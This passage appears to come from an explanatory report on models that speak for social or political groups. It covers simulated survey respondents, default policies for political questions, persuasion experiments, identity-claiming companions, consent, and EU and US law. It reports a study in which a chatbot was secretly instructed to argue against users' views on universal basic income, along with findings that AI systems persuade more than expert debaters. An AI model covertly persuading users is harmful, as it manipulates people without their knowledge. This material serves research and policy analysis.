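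The other deeper objection is that researchers interpret an answer partly by imagining themselves in the participant's place, and they can't do this with much confidence for a language model. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that wanders into a laboratory and presses "2" on a seven-point scale comparing two website designs. Nobody would know whether it preferred the first design or had any preferences at all. A language model is less foreign than the alien because it learned from human text, but researchers still have this difficulty.

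This second objection matters more when a researcher wants to know why people oppose something than when the researcher only wants predictions, because the reason a model gives may not be any real person's reason. Bafna and colleagues could compare a model's forecasts with Baltimore residents' answers without knowing what, if anything, the model meant by its forecasts.

The two sides disagree about whether simulated answers supplement people or replace them. Anthis and colleagues think there is more agreement on this than it seems. They write that critics who would object even to accurate simulation are mostly arguing against "entirely turning to technological solutions", which Anthis and colleagues haven't seen anyone propose. It may be true that no one proposes this for research as a whole, but a single study can still replace all its human participants. Anthis and colleagues hope for complete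 studies with simulated respondents where human research would be impractical or impossible. If a council skips its survey, its residents don't benefit from other councils still surveying theirs.

### Piloting a survey and replacing a consultation

Piloting is the easiest of the four uses to defend because the real survey exposes most errors and members of the group still get to answer it. They may lose some paid work, which Anthis and colleagues list as a possible harm.

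A pilot with simulated respondents can still introduce errors that the real survey won't reveal. Suppose simulated residents never mention keeping one lane of the harbour road open, so the researcher leaves that option off the questionnaire. The real residents then can't choose it, and the results look as if nobody wanted it. A researcher can reduce this risk by interviewing a few real people, particularly from groups that models represent badly, before finalizing the answer options, and by letting respondents write their own answers.

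Using a model in place of residents in a public consultation fails all four tests. The residents suffer the consequences of errors, nobody checks the answers with them, they haven't agreed to be simulated, and they may not know that a simulation took place.

A council could still use the model to supplement its consultation, for example by finding confusing questions, or by predicting which neighbourhoods will object and sending staff there first. A simple test is whether residents' real answers could still change the decision. If the council decides before it asks them, it has replaced their answers with the simulation. Publishing the simulated and real answers separately would let residents see how much the council relied on each.

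### Three policies for political questions

Someone who asks a chatbot about a political issue may not have asked for any group's view, so the developer has to decide what the chatbot should do by default. Stammbach and colleagues, who trained a model on the positions of Swiss parties, set out three possible policies:

- **Refuse.** The chatbot declines anything that could shape political beliefs.
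- **Give an overview.** The chatbot always describes the range of positions.
- **Take a declared side.** The chatbot argues from one political position, and the provider openly declares it, the user chooses it, or both.

The last policy combines two different safeguards. When a provider declares a position, users know about the slant but may be unable to change it. Letting users choose the position allows them to compare several, or to pick only the one they already hold. Evidence from 2026 on how chatbots persuade people suggests that this difference matters.

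In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for assigned positions on ten British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The AI systems moved participants' ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the issues and had spent about eight hours on paid research. The AI systems' advantage over professional canvassers was 5.9 points.

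The AI systems' advantage over debaters seems to come from how much information they supply. When the researchers limited an AI system to the debaters' message length and writing speed, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the system did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more claims were false. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

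Those participants had agreed to a conversation about a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used a specially built chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

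| Measure | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about the policy, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

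The one-point change could easily be due to chance. The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up the policy, and 40% of its users never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. But this rarity doesn't fully explain the small change, because users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, yet their views changed no more. Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

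Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies. However, they changed only the chatbot's written instructions, which is an important limit in applying their results to models trained to hold a viewpoint. They note that further training can make a model more persuasive. A company could also steer users on many subjects at once. Since the slant has to appear in the replies, outsiders could detect it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

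### What the persuasion evidence means for the three policies

People in the openly persuasive conversations recognised what the chatbot was doing and changed their minds anyway, so a provider can't assume that declaring its chatbot's side protects users. Letting users choose the side addresses a different problem, since someone who asks for the Social Democrats' best argument wants to hear it. Neither study tested chatbots whose side the user had chosen. People who always pick their own side might become more certain of it, creating the echo chamber that Stammbach and colleagues say they don't want to build.

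Refusing would prevent most of this persuasion, but the developer would have to decide what counts as political. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, but 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A chatbot that refused all conversations in the last category would refuse about eleven times as many as one that refused only those about elections or voting. Many of the users refused would just want to know how a law works.

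An overview can persuade too. If the number of claims matters as much as Hackenburg and colleagues found, a summary with six claims for one party and two for another could favour the first party, even if every sentence is true. A developer can count each party's claims and compare their length before release.

On this evidence, a sensible default is for the chatbot to give an overview that names its sources, and to give a single party's view to anyone who asks for it. The chatbot should label that view throughout the conversation and drop it when the user asks. It makes more sense to refuse requests for help manipulating other people, such as a request for a thousand messages from invented voters.

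OpenAI's published rules have leaned the same way. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules from an earlier version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. By default, a model was to assume an objective point of view and be willing to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Users could change both defaults, but a separate rule barred models from helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI also embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with refusing all political questions.

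The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it reorganises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, honesty and transparency, and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with the previous one and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

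These values fit a side the user has chosen much better than one the user can't see. But OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications within its boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. If a campaign group builds an app on an OpenAI model, the group is the developer, and the app's users may never see the group's instructions. Anyone assessing such an app has to look at those instructions as well as OpenAI's rules.

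### Summarising party positions for voters

Stammbach and colleagues tested their overview method, in which a second model summarises one answer per party, on the question about equal opportunities in education. The summary of untrained ChatGPT's answers wrongly showed a broad consensus in favour of more state action, while the summary of the trained model's answers showed real disagreements.

But even the better summary attributes its positions only to "some parties" and "others". A voter can't use it to choose a party, and no party can tell whether the summary misrepresents it. A more useful overview would name each party, give its position in a sentence or two, and link to a dated statement by the party or one of its candidates. The material for this exists on smartvote, the source of the training data, where 85% of Swiss candidates have a profile. One in five voters consults smartvote.

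This use does well on all four questions if it includes names and links. Errors can affect many voters, but readers can check each position, the parties have chosen to publish their positions, and the links show the sources. The developer should also send each party its summary before an election and correct mistakes quickly. Keeping the tool current is still difficult, because a model trained on comments from 2015 to 2023 can't reflect a party's later policy reversals. Stammbach and colleagues advise against commercial use of their models, which still produce fabricated claims. They also included only parties that operate within the limits of the constitution, and leave open how a model should handle extremist parties. Anyone who builds such a tool has to decide how to handle them and tell voters what they decided.

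### A companion that claims an identity

A companion is a chatbot that offers friendship or emotional support. Having one claim to be a Black woman, as Meta's character Liv did, or a retired German miner is the hardest of the four uses to defend. It has the same faults as Liv, and few groups have anyone who could agree to the portrayal on the group's behalf.

Users may also come to rely on it more over time. Users' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the four weeks of ordinary use before Velez and colleagues began their experiment. That increase is small, and these people used the chatbot for everyday tasks, not for company. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship, but the persuaders in their study were strangers.

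In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who had talked to an unfamiliar AI system gave about 21 pence more on average than those who had talked about something unrelated. Talking to professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 7 pence. A company that sells subscriptions or gifts through a companion could use the same ability to persuade to increase its sales. The AI system had no assigned social identity, so the study doesn't show whether claiming one would add to the effect.

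A companion chatbot with a fixed, openly fictional biography is easier to defend if it doesn't claim to speak for a group. When a user asks what Black women think about something, it can step out of character and describe what surveys or named writers have found. A company should have the chatbot speak from a group's experience in the first person only if the company can show whose experience it used and that those people agreed to its use.

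### Consent and control when no one speaks for the whole group

A party's leadership can approve a summary of the party's policies, but no one has the authority to approve a summary of views on behalf of women, conservatives or Germans. Even if a poll shows that most people in a group approve of a project, their approval doesn't commit the people who object.

Individuals can agree to the use of their own words. A developer who asks them should explain that a model will imitate their group, because agreeing to answer a survey doesn't include agreeing to that. The developer can then name the viewpoint after the people who took part. "Conservatives who contributed to this project" is a less impressive label than "conservatives", but it doesn't imply that people who weren't asked have agreed.

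Data from public forums seldom come with this kind of agreement. In their ethics statement, Haller and colleagues promise to protect the privacy of people who use OpinionGPT, but don't discuss the people whose Reddit posts they trained it on. Those people were writing for other forum users, and many probably didn't expect a model to answer in their place.

Beyond initial permission, Agnew and colleagues want members of the group to help decide what the project is for, to monitor whether the model still reflects their views, and to have ways to object and seek redress. They accept that people may prefer to give up this role, but want developers to ask them.

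Collective Constitutional AI gave members of the public some influence over a chatbot's rules. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on them, then trained a model on the resulting list. Participants voted as individuals, so nobody had to speak for all Americans. But the organisers decided how to combine the proposals and favoured those with support across different groups of voters. That is reasonable for an assistant that everyone will use. A model of a group's viewpoint also needs the proposals that divided people, or it will make the group look more united than it is.

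Contributors' control over their data after training depends on the developer's records. For example, if a contributor to a German adapter changes their mind about taking part, the developer can remove that person's examples and retrain the adapter, but only if the records link each example to the person who wrote it. This is harder if a model turned survey answers into many new sentences, because the developer must remove every sentence based on that person's answers.

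A group member who calls an answer wrong may only disagree with it. The developer should correct the model if the adapter generates a statement that most Germans oppose a policy when surveys show that most support it. If the answer gives a view that a minority really holds, it may be better to add how common that view is.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to personal data that reveal someone's political opinions or racial or ethnic origin. An organisation may process such data only under an exception, such as when the person has explicitly consented, when the person has clearly chosen to make the data public, or for certain research with safeguards. People can withdraw their consent. The regulation doesn't cover data that nobody can trace back to a person, so published poll percentages are much easier to use than forum posts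 under usernames. A router that guesses a user's politics from their messages may also be processing protected data, even if the training data were anonymous.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. They would cover many companion chatbots and some party summaries, but they don't require a provider to explain whose views a persona draws on. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, so developers should check the current text.

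In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user." In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put matching terms in their contracts. A model that answers as a conservative or a liberal when the user asks seems to fit the exception, while a hidden default slant doesn't. The order covers only government purchases, so it doesn't stop a company from selling a partisan chatbot to the public.

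### Releasing the model

A developer also has to decide who can get a copy of the model. Haller and colleagues feared that people would use OpinionGPT to polarise debates, spread harmful ideologies or manipulate public opinion, so they kept the trained model private. The public could ask it questions on a website, and researchers could apply for access through a protected connection.

Withholding the model prevents people from removing the labels and running it unsupervised on their own computers. It doesn't stop them from copying answers off the website. They could also build a similar model, because the paper names the 13 forums and describes the filters and training settings, and both the Reddit archive and the base model were available. Withholding the model therefore mainly makes misuse slower and more expensive. It also makes independent testing harder, although researchers with access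 can still run many of the tests.

Stammbach and colleagues, by contrast, published their code and data. The training comments were already public statements by candidates, so releasing them exposed little private information. The release also lets other researchers look for errors in how the model represents each party. There is more reason to withhold code and data when the training text comes from private individuals, or when the model's output could pass for an ordinary voter's writing.

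Whatever the developer releases, users need to know what the group labels mean. The table below lists what the documentation should state, with examples from the two projects.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Whom each viewpoint represents | Americans who post on one Reddit forum, not all Americans |
| How people qualified as members | They answered in a forum reserved for the group, under rules that volunteer moderators enforce |
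| Sources and amounts | 20,000 question–answer pairs for Americans and 11,000 for Germans, along with the number of people who wrote them |
| Dates | Reddit posts from June 2005 to December 2022, or comments from the Swiss elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023 |
| Languages | English only for OpinionGPT. The Swiss training comments are 75.5% German, 22.2% French and 2.2% Italian |
| What the answers reproduce | Replies that readers voted for, which may not match how common each opinion is |
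| Consent and correction | What contributors agreed to, and how they can withdraw or report an error |
| Known failures | OpinionGPT's answer as a woman came from an Australian point of view |
| Unsuitable uses | Commercial use of the Swiss models |

The dates of the training data matter because a model reflects the attitudes in that data until someone retrains it. Agnew and colleagues give the example of social media users' worries about privacy, which changed after March 2018. A model trained before then would still give the older view, and nothing in its answers would show that the view was out of date.

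The list of failures should include results that readers wouldn't guess from the labels. When Haller and colleagues had each version of OpinionGPT complete sentences about people, the liberal version wrote negative completions most often for four of the five race and gender groups tested. Someone choosing a version to moderate a forum might have assumed the opposite. The documentation should give such results separately for every group, with the test date and model version. The developer should repeat the tests after each retraining.
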